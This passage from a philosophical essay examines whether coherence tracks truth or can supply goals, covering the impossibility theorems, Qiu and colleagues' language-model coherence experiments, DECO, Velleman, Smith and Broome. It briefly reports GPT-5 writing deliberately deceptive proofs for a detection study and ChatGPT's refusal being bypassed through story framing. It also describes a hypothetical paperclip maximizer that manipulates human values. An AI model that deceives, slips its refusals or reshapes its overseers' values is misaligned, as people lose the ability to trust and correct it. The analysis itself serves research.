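With good sources, the penguin report makes the whole set much more likely to be true, because all three sources are unlikely to have erred in ways that fit together so well. Klein and Warfield's result still holds when the sources are very poor.

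In *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, Merricks (1995) objects to judging a set of beliefs by whether all of them are true. In Klein and Warfield's example, a detective has strong evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then discovers that Dunnit has an identical twin. She now has one more belief that could be false, but her belief that Dunnit is guilty is more likely to be true, and Merricks thinks this is what we should care about. He points out that someone who wanted only to avoid false beliefs should withhold belief about almost everything. An agent scored only on consistency would also do well to hold few beliefs.

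Shogenji similarly observed that someone who believes only that some rocks are heavier than others and that some animals sometimes sleep is almost certainly right about everything, while medical science as a whole is far more coherent but surely contains errors. He concluded that we should compare only sets of beliefs whose individual probabilities multiply to the same product. Among such sets, a higher value of his ratio always means a higher joint probability. Olsson (2001) replies in *Why Coherence Is Not Truth Conducive* that this product is the denominator of Shogenji's ratio, so holding it fixed removes part of what the ratio measures. He compares this to testing how lifestyle affects blood pressure while making everyone eat the same food. This is a fair criticism of the ratio, but Shogenji's example still suggests that an agent should have to answer specific questions before anyone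 compares how coherent its answers are.

### The impossibility results

Perhaps some better measure would always track truth, as long as the sources were independent and partly reliable. Two theorems show that no measure can do this under quite weak assumptions. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, set out one of them, which they had first published in 2003, as a conflict among four principles:

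- **Separability:** the more coherent a set of reports is, the more confident we may be that it is true, other things being equal.
- **Holism:** coherence applies to sets of claims of any size.
- **Ordering:** we can rank any two sets by coherence, and the rankings never run in a circle.
- **Probabilism:** a set's coherence depends only on the probabilities of its claims and their combinations.

Their proof uses two sets of three claims. Both have the same prior chance of being wholly true, and the sources are equally reliable.

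| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior chance that no claim is false | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one is false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two are false | 10% | 70% |
| All three are false | 55% | 5% |
| Chance that all are true after reports from good sources (x = 0.1) | 61% | 65% |
| The same with poorer sources (x = 0.5) | 17% | 15% |

Good sources rarely make two mistakes at once, so the main danger is a single false claim, which is more likely in set A. Poorer sources can easily make two, which counts against set B. If a measure of coherence ranks A above B, the set it ranks higher is therefore less likely to be true when the sources are good. If it ranks B above A, the same happens when they are poorer. The ranking can't change with the quality of the sources, because it depends only on the probabilities of the claims. This conflict doesn't arise for sets of two claims with the same prior chance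 of being wholly true, at least on the measures philosophers had proposed by then, but it does arise for sets of three.

Bovens and Hartmann give up Ordering. They measure how much a set of reports raises confidence, as a share of the boost that perfectly agreeing reports would have given. One set is at least as coherent as another only if its share is at least as large at every level of reliability. Sets A and B are therefore not comparable. This is a sensible view of coherence, but it doesn't suit a maximizer, which has to rank any two options.

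Olsson's 2005 theorem requires only two witnesses who report the same thing. It lets our opinion of the witnesses change as their reports come in, and it holds fixed the initial chance that they are reliable while the prior probability of what they report varies. A small example shows the kind of reversal involved. Suppose each witness is either reliable and names the culprit, or unreliable and picks a suspect at random, and both name John. If each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable, John's guilt is 90% probable with two equally likely suspects and 93% probable with ten. If the chance is only 10%, those probabilities are 60% and 33%. With ten suspects, two witnesses are less likely to agree by chance, but John is also less likely to be guilty in the first place, and which effect is larger depends on how likely the witnesses are to be reliable.

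A measure that gives the two cases different scores will therefore be wrong about one kind of witness. This theorem doesn't apply to relative overlap, because relative overlap gives every case of complete agreement the same score, but Bovens and Hartmann's theorem still applies to it.

Several philosophers have replied that the theorems hold the wrong conditions equal, and that coherence would track truth if we compared only sets that also matched in certain other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that with enough such conditions, coherence would lead to truth by definition. Others accept the theorems and look for a weaker connection. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, by almost every established measure of coherence, the more coherent of two sets was usually also the more probable. Olsson and Stefan Schubert showed that greater coherence can make it more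 likely that the sources are reliable, at least in a standard case, but Schubert later proved that this does not hold in general for any measure of coherence.

Angere's result helps explain why people rely on coherence. A detective who meets an ordinary mix of stories does well to prefer the coherent ones. A maximizer is in a worse position because it searches a huge number of possible sets of beliefs for the highest score, and a rule that usually works may fail at the extremes it finds. Incoherence is still a good reason to recheck one's beliefs.

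### Coherence as a short description

Qiu and colleagues take a different approach, in which a pretrained language model supplies all the probabilities. They start with a fixed list of questions and define the coherence of a complete set of answers as

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁ and a₂) + …

Here P(a₂ | a₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second answer given the first. The sum equals the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers if the order of the questions makes no difference. For real language models, this condition holds only approximately.

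The negative of the sum is the length in bits of the shortest description of the answers, using a code based on the model. A set of answers with probability 1/8 takes three bits to describe, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Maximizing coherence therefore means finding the answers with the shortest description in this code.

Philosophers rejected joint probability as a measure of coherence. Two witnesses who both accuse John agree completely, while one who says "John or James" and another who says "John or Mary" agree only in part. Yet the joint probability is the same in both cases, because each pair of reports is true only if John did it. As Klein and Warfield emphasized, adding a statement to a set also can't raise the set's joint probability. Every term in Qiu and colleagues' formula is zero or negative, so if the list of questions weren't fixed, an agent would do best by answering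 none of them.

Their main example is about sauces. The table gives the share of people who choose each combination for burgers and fries.

| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Something else on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on fries | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Ketchup on fries | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Something else on fries | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

On each food separately, mayonnaise is the least popular choice, at 30% against 35% for each of the others. But mayonnaise on both foods is the most common combination, and so the most coherent pair of answers. It takes 1.74 bits to describe, compared with 2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

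Suppose we use these answers to predict what a randomly chosen person eats. Answering mayonnaise for both foods gets both right 30% of the time, while answering mustard and ketchup gets both right 17.5% of the time. But for each food alone, mayonnaise is right 30% of the time and the alternatives 35%. So even when the probabilities are perfectly accurate, the most coherent set of answers can contain fewer correct answers on average than a less coherent one. Mayonnaise is the better choice by Klein and Warfield's standard, and mustard and ketchup by Merricks's. Qiu and colleagues' theorems are about the share of individual answers that are right, which is closer to Merricks's standard.

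Finding the most coherent set can also be difficult. Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer to it, given the current answers to the others. If the search starts with mustard and ketchup, it can never reach mayonnaise on both, because nobody in the table combines mayonnaise with anything else. Giving those combinations a small probability makes the move possible, but the search may take a long time to make it.

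### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose we know the correct answers to N questions drawn at random from the list, and compare a set of answers with them. Write L for the length of the set's description in bits. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between its accuracy on those N questions and its accuracy on the whole list is at most

√((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

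This bound holds for every set of answers at once, so it still applies after a search for the best one. With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, a set that takes 10 bits to describe has a true accuracy within about 11 percentage points of its measured accuracy. At 100 bits the margin is about 32 points, and at 1,000 bits it is over 100, which makes the bound useless.

The bound doesn't imply that coherent answers are correct. If a very coherent set gets only 20% of the known answers right, the theorem implies that it also does badly on the rest of the list. Coherence makes the check against known answers more trustworthy, but somebody has to supply those answers.

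The guarantee depends heavily on the model. Suppose we choose the set of answers with the highest accuracy on the known questions minus the margin above. With 10,000 known answers and the same δ, the chosen set is guaranteed to be at least 80% accurate if the true answers take 100 bits to describe, but only 37% if they take 1,000 bits. The method therefore works best with a model that already predicts the true answers well.

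Qiu and colleagues' worst-case theorem compares probability distributions that could be used to set the penalty on long descriptions. When δ is very small, the distribution closest in relative entropy to the one that generated the true answers gives the best lower bound on accuracy. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation we can get in practice.

They caution that the method with the best lower bound is not necessarily the most accurate, since the bound may be loose, and that a method that is best in the worst case can be less accurate than others in typical cases. They haven't compared coherence with other penalties experimentally, and they call that comparison the most important direction for future work.

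There is another gap when nobody has correct answers, the situation that makes coherence attractive. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already encodes its training examples, so maximizing coherence alone is roughly equivalent to fitting those examples with a penalty for long descriptions. They conjecture this equivalence and support it with a heuristic argument.

They also discuss whether the method would settle on a coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory, and answer that most such theories conflict with what the model learned in pretraining and so score badly. For the method to work, the true answers must be more coherent under the model than the answers it gives on average. If they are not, the search may end in a coherent but false system. The appeal to pretraining is a reasonable reply to the isolation objection, since the training data came from outside the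 system. It only partly answers the alternative-systems objection, because a maximizer picks the most coherent set, and a false set can be more coherent than the true one even if the true one is more coherent than average.

### What happened in the experiments

Qiu and colleagues tried the method on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each run used 100 problems and lasted 40 rounds. In each round of the most successful version, the model saw a random quarter of its current answers as examples, without being told which answers were correct, and then answered the other problems again.

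Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy rose from 24.9% at the start to 35.6% at the end. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but a user would need the correct answers to identify that round. In a repeat of the experiment with 200 additional problems that never appeared among the examples, accuracy on those problems rose from 30.5% to 38.1%.

The model therefore learned something that carried over to new problems, but perhaps not much about mathematics. Its developers report a score of 44.4% on GSM8K with a different prompt, so the method may mostly have brought out an ability the model already had. The experiment also lacked a comparison with examples with random answers. Such examples closed much of the gap in Shrivastava and colleagues' tests of similar methods.

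In preliminary runs, the model drew every new answer using only the current examples. Results then varied much more between runs, and some runs showed mode collapse, in which the answers narrow to a small range. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the search had found answers with high coherence and low accuracy. They reduced the problem by drawing each new answer from an equal mixture of two sources, the model with the current examples and the model with its original prompt. The second source is an external constraint that the search can't alter.

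Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows how a search for coherence can change answers when correctness plays no part. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job, and ran 2,048 rounds. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. An answer about photosynthesis came to include the phrase "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They describe this setup as lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave less consistent results in the same direction.

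**Detecting deception.** Qiu and colleagues had more encouraging results when they used coherence to judge answers instead of choosing them. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related problems in advanced mathematics, along with solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored them one at a time. But the honest solutions scored higher on the logarithm of Shogenji's ratio, which measures how much more probable the solutions in a group are together than separately.

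Qiu and colleagues suggest that a liar can make each solution plausible on its own, but that the solutions fit together less well because they have to avoid true statements that would expose the liar. Their further claim that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful is too strong, because a false theory can also be worked out consistently. GPT-5 wrote these deceptive solutions on request, and Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would catch a model trained against it.

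### Where the truth comes from

In both literatures, the value of coherence depends on something already being reliable. Agreement between witnesses raises the probability of a claim only if each witness is more likely to report it when it is true than when it is false. A search for short descriptions favours true answers only if the model can already describe them more briefly than false ones.

The witness model also suggests a weakness in relying on pretrained models, which learn from text whose authors often copy one another. If a thousand web pages repeat a mistake from one encyclopedia, they provide no more evidence than a single witness, but a model trained on them may give the mistake a high probability. The false answer would then be more coherent, and searching harder would make the model more likely to choose it.

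## Can coherence produce goals, or only order existing ones?

Coherence makes a belief more probable only if some of the agent's sources are already reliable. Goals don't come from sources in this way, so it is less clear what coherence among them could build on. The claim that coherence can guide an agent's goals could mean that it helps the agent choose among goals it already has, or that it can give goals to an agent that has none. People can easily overlook the difference because hunger, affection and ambition always give them goals to sort, whereas a newly built machine has only whatever goals its designer and training gave it.

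### Choosing a plan by coherence

Thagard and Millgram (1997), in *Inference to the best plan*, tell a story about Howard, an expert on decision theory who can't decide whether to accept a job offer from Harvard. When a friend suggests that he calculate which choice has the higher expected utility, Howard replies, annoyed, that this is a serious decision. Thagard and Millgram propose that he instead look for the package of actions and goals that fits together best, and they wrote a program called DECO to do this.

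DECO represents each action and each goal as a unit in a network, with an activation between −1 and 1. A positive link joins two items if one helps to achieve the other, and each then tends to raise the other's activation. Items that are hard to combine have a negative link. The program updates all the units together until their activations settle, then accepts items above 0 and rejects those below, so it can reject goals as well as actions.

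Howard's three basic goals are to increase scientific understanding, keep his family happy and keep himself happy. Moving would bring him prestige, a higher salary, excitement and a better intellectual environment. Staying would bring his own comfort and his family's comfort. Each of these benefits supports at least one basic goal. Six two-step routes connect moving to the goals, such as the one through salary to his own happiness, but only two connect staying to them. This difference helps to explain why DECO accepts moving and rejects staying, although DECO doesn't decide by counting routes. His own comfort also ends up with little support, because it conflicts with excitement.

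The basic goals get their influence from a special unit that is always active. The designer links it to each goal that matters for its own sake, with a strength between 0 and 1 called the goal's priority. Every other unit starts at 0 and can gain activation only through its links. If every goal's priority is 0, all these other units stay at 0.

| Goals with a priority of their own | What Howard does |
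|---|---|
| Scientific understanding, his family's happiness, his own happiness | Moves |
| The same three, plus comfort for himself and for his family | Stays |
| None | The network accepts and rejects nothing |

Thagard and Millgram report the first two results, and the third follows from how the program works. The same links join the actions and goals in all three cases, and only the priorities differ. Thagard and Millgram say the priorities come from "intrinsic or other non-coherence reasons", such as biological needs, indoctrination and comparison with other people.

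They also describe people who seem to get new goals from coherence. Someone who likes to run every day may decide to train for a marathon to give the running a purpose. An academic torn between teaching and research may decide to write a book based on a course, which serves both. Each person adopts a goal because it fits what they already care about, and a theory that only looks for means to fixed ends would have trouble explaining this. But the runner already liked running, and the academic already cared about teaching and research. DECO also does not address how new goals enter the system, as Thagard and Millgram note, so a goal like the marathon has to be proposed before the network can accept it.

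Goals can also support each other in a circle. A person might want a job in order to buy food and survive, then enjoy the job so much that she wants to survive in order to keep it. Thagard and Millgram see nothing wrong with such a circle, and they are probably right about people who already have one. In DECO, however, the goals in a circle stay at an activation of 0 if the circle has no link to the special unit.

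In *Deliberative coherence*, Millgram and Thagard (1996) claim only that choosing the right plan is "often" choosing the more coherent one. This is plausible for Howard. It would be much less plausible for an agent that could set its own priorities, because that agent could avoid every hard choice by giving no priority to any goal that conflicts with another.

### Acting so as to make sense to oneself

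The philosopher David Velleman gives coherence a larger role. He thinks that whatever people do deliberately, they do partly to make sense to themselves. His example in *Responses to Critics* (Velleman 2014) starts with someone crying uncontrollably. If she couldn't think of anything to cry about, her tears would taper off. But when she recognizes her grief, crying seems to her the thing to do, and she settles down to a good cry. According to Velleman, the crying has now become an action, because a drive toward self-understanding helps guide it.

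This drive can select among goals, and it also explains some reasons for acting that aren't about achieving a further result. Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, gives the examples of someone who turns down wine because he doesn't drink and someone who arrives early because he is punctual. Each does what fits his picture of himself. If Howard thought of himself as a man who never leaves his home town, he would find it harder to make sense of accepting the Harvard job, and for Velleman that would be a reason to refuse it.

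In Velleman's account, the drive toward self-understanding acts alongside other motives. Grief is the crying woman's main motive, and he writes that the drive "can only oppose or reinforce" it. In his 2004 replies, he holds that a reason for acting must refer to something that already moves the agent. Without such a motive, an action would not make sense to the agent, so the drive would have nothing to reinforce.

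The limit also shows in how people predict their own actions. The review *Practical Reflection* (1992), named after Velleman's book, explains that people can get true beliefs about themselves either by observing what they do or by doing what they believe they will do. Velleman thinks they mostly use the second method. At lunch, someone who expects to have the salad will order it, making the belief true. Expecting the soup would have worked equally well, much as Bob was right about his jump across the chasm whichever outcome he was certain of. The wish for self-knowledge therefore doesn't settle what to eat, so appetite has to determine the choice.

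A person's picture of herself sometimes creates a desire. Velleman cites experiments in which people came to want things that researchers had induced them to choose, or to show emotions that researchers had induced them to think they had. These experiments are the best evidence in his work that coherence can supply goals. But the researchers decided which choice or emotion to induce, and the subjects would presumably have made sense of a different one just as readily.

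Velleman's theory does give everyone one goal, self-understanding. *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency* explains that he takes this motive to be present in anyone who can respond to reasons. A critic might ask why anyone should care about being that kind of agent. Velleman answers that a person who asks this is already thinking about what to do, and is therefore already trying to make sense of what she does. This answer has some force against a person who is deliberating, but it doesn't help someone designing a machine, who can build it with or without the motive.

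If people want to understand themselves, they might do best by living as predictably as possible. Someone could eat the same lunch every day, avoid new people and never consider another job offer. This resembles the dark-room problem, except that the aim is self-understanding rather than low surprise.

Velleman replies that the aim is conditional. Rational people try to believe a thing only if it is true, but they need some other reason to take an interest in it, so they don't try to collect as many true beliefs as they can about, say, the number of tiles on a floor. In the same way, he says, people try to do a thing only if it makes sense, but they also need a motive for doing it. Howard has no motive to spend his life in an empty room, so being able to understand himself easily there doesn't count in favour of it.

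This reply works well if self-understanding is a condition that an action must meet, but less well when Howard has to choose between two actions that both meet it. Velleman says that someone choosing among actions aims to do whichever makes more sense. Howard surely has some motive for his quiet routine, and it may well make more sense to him than an uncertain future at Harvard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* reports a related objection from Paul Katsafanas, who argues that Velleman can't show that people aim at more self-understanding rather than less. If Katsafanas is right, the theory can't explain how Howard could have more reason to take one option than the other. If Velleman instead treats more self-understanding as better, the quiet routine gains an advantage whenever Howard has any motive for it. A designer who turned self-understanding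 into a score would face this problem, because a maximizer always picks the option with the higher score.

A preference for what makes sense also protects bad goals. In a review of Velleman's *How We Get Along*, Hazlett (2009) describes a committed racist who cannot make sense of herself drinking from the same fountain as people she despises. Velleman's theory seems to give her a reason to avoid it. Velleman thinks this preference favours morality in the long run, because people understand themselves and each other more easily when they share honest and general rules, but he describes this as a pressure, not a guarantee. A group of racists could also have simple rules that all its members understood.

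### Would fully coherent agents want the same things?

Michael Smith made a stronger claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that what a person has reason to do is whatever a fully rational version of that person would want her to do. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made her desires as coherent and unified as possible. Smith thought all such people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. If he was right, coherence would lead an agent to the right goals regardless of which goals it started with.

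Smith's method for unifying desires into a coherent set can produce new ones. Suppose a woman wants to help her sister, her neighbour and a sick colleague. She may notice that a general desire to help people in need would explain and justify all three desires. If she adopts it, she gains a reason to help strangers, which none of her original desires gave her.

The same method works on cruel desires. Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. Suppose he began by wanting to hurt a senator, a slave and a rival. A general desire to cause suffering would explain and justify all three desires and give him a reason to hurt strangers too. His desires would then be as unified as the woman's. The two sets of desires resemble the mirror-image solutions that score equally well under Thagard's rule.

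Sharon Street discussed Caligula in a 2009 paper, along with other "ideally coherent eccentrics" from the work of earlier philosophers. These include John Rawls's man who wants only to count blades of grass, and Derek Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Street disagrees with the many philosophers who think such people must be making a mistake. She argues that we judge them by imagining ordinary people with odd habits, whose many other desires would conflict with the odd one. The real Caligula was almost certainly not coherent. If we carefully imagine a being who cares about nothing except causing suffering, he seems more like an alien than like someone who has made an error. Street accepts that such a being would have reason to do as he does, but she also thinks the rest of us would have excellent reasons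 to stop him.

Smith could reply that Caligula only appears coherent. In later work he argued that an ideal agent needs certain desires whatever else it wants. For example, an agent that badly wants something to be true may start to believe it without evidence, so an ideal agent must want not to interfere with its own ability to form accurate beliefs. Smith extended this to the agent's future self and then to other agents. The argument is reasonable where it concerns the agent's own abilities, since Caligula needs accurate beliefs to find his victims. The extension to other people is much harder to defend, because Caligula can want to protect his own abilities and destroy everyone else's without any conflict between his plans.

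Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tried to derive morality from consistency in a different way. Anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and a basic level of well-being. According to Gewirth, such a person must therefore claim a right to both, and consistency then requires granting the same right to everyone else who acts for purposes. The weak point is the claim to a right. Caligula can want freedom, and fight anyone who tries to take it away, without believing that he or anyone else has a right to it. He contradicts himself only if he makes a moral claim, and nothing requires him to make one.

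In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong mentions Gewirth's argument as one of several that lead people to expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to behave morally. He argues against that expectation. The theoretical agent AIXI pursues whatever reward its designer chooses and is equally effective with all of them. For agents that could really exist, Armstrong argues that if no efficient agent could have a particular goal, then even a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive would fail to build one with that goal. He finds this extraordinarily hard to believe, and makes exceptions only for goals that are too complicated to use or that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

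Armstrong defines intelligence as effectiveness in achieving goals, so his argument doesn't refute Smith, who could say that an effective but cruel machine is not fully rational. Armstrong deliberately leaves that dispute aside. For a designer, though, the definition of "rational" matters less than what the machine does. If a machine can plan well, keep its beliefs accurate and avoid conflicts among its aims while pursuing a terrible goal, training it to be coherent in those respects will not remove the goal.

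### Dropping the end instead of taking the means

Even an agent that starts with good goals can become more coherent by giving them up. The philosopher John Broome has studied what rationality requires of someone who intends to achieve an end. Suppose Howard intends to take the Harvard job and believes he must sell his house to do so, but he does not intend to sell it. Something is wrong with this combination. A simple rule would be that if Howard intends to take the job, rationality requires him to intend to sell the house.

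Broome thinks this rule is mistaken, and a less innocent example shows why. Suppose a burglar intends to rob a shop and believes that he needs a crowbar. The simple rule would have rationality require him to intend to get one, when he could just as well call off the robbery. Broome therefore applies the requirement to the whole combination:

Rationality requires that (if you intend E, and believe that M is necessary for E, then you intend M).

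Philosophers call this a wide-scope requirement, because "rationality requires" covers everything inside the brackets. Howard can comply in three ways.

| What Howard changes | What he then intends |
|---|---|
| He decides to sell the house | To take the job and sell the house |
| He gives up the job | Neither |
| He stops believing that he has to sell | To take the job and keep the house |

The requirement permits all three changes. If Howard had no evidence that he could keep the house, the last change would be foolish because of that lack of evidence, not because his attitudes failed to fit together. An agent that intends nothing satisfies every requirement of this form, just as an empty belief base scores zero on every inconsistency measure.

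Wide scope suits people because they usually have good reasons for their goals and won't drop them just to avoid a conflict. A coherence maximizer has no such reasons, so if selling the house takes effort and giving up the job takes none, it will give up the job.

Broome proposed other requirements, including one that intentions persist. Roughly, someone who has decided to do something should go on intending to do it unless something cancels the decision, such as reconsidering it. Under this requirement, Howard can't simply forget about Harvard, but he can still reconsider whenever an intention becomes inconvenient. An agent that chooses when to reconsider has the same freedom as one that chooses which beliefs to give up.

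Other philosophers, including Niko Kolodny, doubt that the different ways of complying are equally good. If Howard believes that he has conclusive reason to take the job, he can't sensibly avoid selling the house by dropping that belief, unless he has found some fault in it. This seems right about how people should reason. But Howard's basis for choosing one way of complying over another is his view of the reasons for taking the job, and an agent with no view about what is worth doing would have no such basis.

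### Reflective equilibrium as a formula

One way to stop an agent from discarding its goals is to count its starting point as part of the score. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun did this in 2021 when they turned reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they agree, into a mathematical model. The agent has a set of commitments, which are the judgements it currently accepts, and a theory made up of a few principles. The model scores the pair on three criteria:

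- **Account:** how closely the theory's consequences match the current commitments.
- **Systematicity:** how much follows from how few principles.
- **Faithfulness:** how many of the initial commitments the agent has kept.

With the standard weights, the total score is

0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Each criterion is scored as 1 − x², where x measures how far the agent falls short. For faithfulness, x is the number of initial commitments the agent has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of yes-or-no questions under discussion. For account, x is the sum of the penalties divided by the same number, with a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or leaves unexplained and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which the agent has no commitment. A theory with a single principle gets the maximum score for systematicity.

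Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara have each made a promise that has become inconvenient to keep. The agent starts out believing that Ana and Ben should keep their promises but Cara should not. It also considers two principles, that people should always keep their promises and that people should break any promise that has become inconvenient. The three cases and two principles make five questions. The last column of the table shows the scores for an agent that starts with no commitments.

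| Where the agent ends up | Starts with the three judgements | Starts with none |
|---|---|---|
| "Always keep promises", and everything that follows | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| "Break inconvenient promises", and everything that follows | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| "Always keep promises", with the three judgements unchanged | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| "Always keep promises", with no commitments | 0.933 | 0.969 |

The agent that starts with three judgements does best by accepting that promises should always be kept and changing its mind about Cara. This is a sensible use of coherence, since two of the agent's judgements count against the third. If it had started with the opposite judgement about each person, the scores of the top two rows would have swapped. For the agent that starts with no judgements, the two principles tie, so the model gives it no reason to prefer either.

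Faithfulness also stops an agent from discarding its commitments one at a time, which the rules of belief revision allowed. The model always compares the current commitments with the initial ones, so discarding them gradually incurs the same penalty as discarding them all at once. This protection needs an external constraint that prevents the agent from rewriting the record of its initial commitments.

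The protection is also weak. Any single principle, combined with exactly those commitments that follow from it, gets the maximum score for account and systematicity, so it scores at least 0.90 overall even if it reverses everything the agent first believed. Faithfulness can break a tie between simple theories, but it can't prevent a simple theory from replacing a set of messy judgements that contradict it. A designer could give faithfulness more weight, but the agent would then hold on to its bad starting judgements as firmly as its good ones.

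Qiu and colleagues note that later researchers have added chance to such models and simulated groups of people who each look for an equilibrium. They add that this work has used very simple sets of beliefs, usually without any learning. It therefore provides little evidence about how a large language model would revise its values. However, the tie in the table doesn't depend on the size of the model, because two opposite principles can be equally simple and fit equally well with judgements chosen to match them.

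### Optimizing for "wisdom"

The proposal to optimize AI for "wisdom" tries to get around this by including human values among the things that must agree. The seven factors are humanity's values, the agent's values, the environment, and the agent's evidence, beliefs, plans and actions. An agent is wise to the extent that each factor is internally consistent and consistent with the others. For instance, an agent is unwise if its plans don't serve its values or its beliefs don't reflect its evidence.

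To keep the task manageable, the proposal suggests checking only the factors that directly influence each other. There are six such links:

1. Humanity's values and the agent's values
2. The agent's values and its beliefs
3. The environment and the agent's evidence
4. Its evidence and its beliefs
5. Its beliefs and its plans
6. Its plans and its actions

The proposal's test case is a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The proposal's proponents grant that it would be consistent across almost all the factors and would fail only because its values differ from humanity's. It satisfies five of the six links. An agent with humane values that gathered poor evidence and often failed to carry out its plans would satisfy only four. If every link counted equally, the paperclip maximizer would be the wiser of the two.

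The proponents therefore say that agreement with humanity's values should count for much more than the rest. If it has weight w and each of the other links has weight 1, the humane agent scores higher whenever w is above 2. Such a weight gives the right answer, but it comes from a judgement that human values matter more than efficient planning, not from coherence. As the proponents say, once the other five links are perfect, making the agent wiser is the same as aligning it with human values. The designer still has the original problem of how to do that.

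The proposal's first readers raised other difficulties. One objected that wisdom depends more on getting important decisions right than on being consistent. Another thought the proposal left so much undefined that it was hard to tell whether it would work or exactly why it might not. A third liked the idea and thought developers could build training loops around it with existing systems, but pointed out that making an agent's actions fit its values also makes the agent more capable. Developers would therefore need to be confident that the agent's values were good before training the later links. The reader said the main unknown was how to detect whether they were.

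It is hard to tell what an agent values from its behavior alone. In the proposal's own example, ChatGPT would refuse to explain how to make explosives, but users could get the explanation by asking for it as part of a story. Its actions conflicted with its stated values, but an observer who saw only what it wrote couldn't tell whether the fault lay in its values, its beliefs or its plans. It may not have held the stated value at all, in which case training its actions to fit its real values would have made matters worse.

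Including humanity's values as a factor also creates a new degenerate solution. An agent can make its values consistent with humanity's by changing either set. The proposal treats humanity's values as external to the agent but allows that the agent's actions can influence them. A paperclip maximizer that persuaded everyone to care only about paperclips would satisfy all six links. To rule this out, a designer would have to specify whose values count, at what time, and which influences on them are legitimate.
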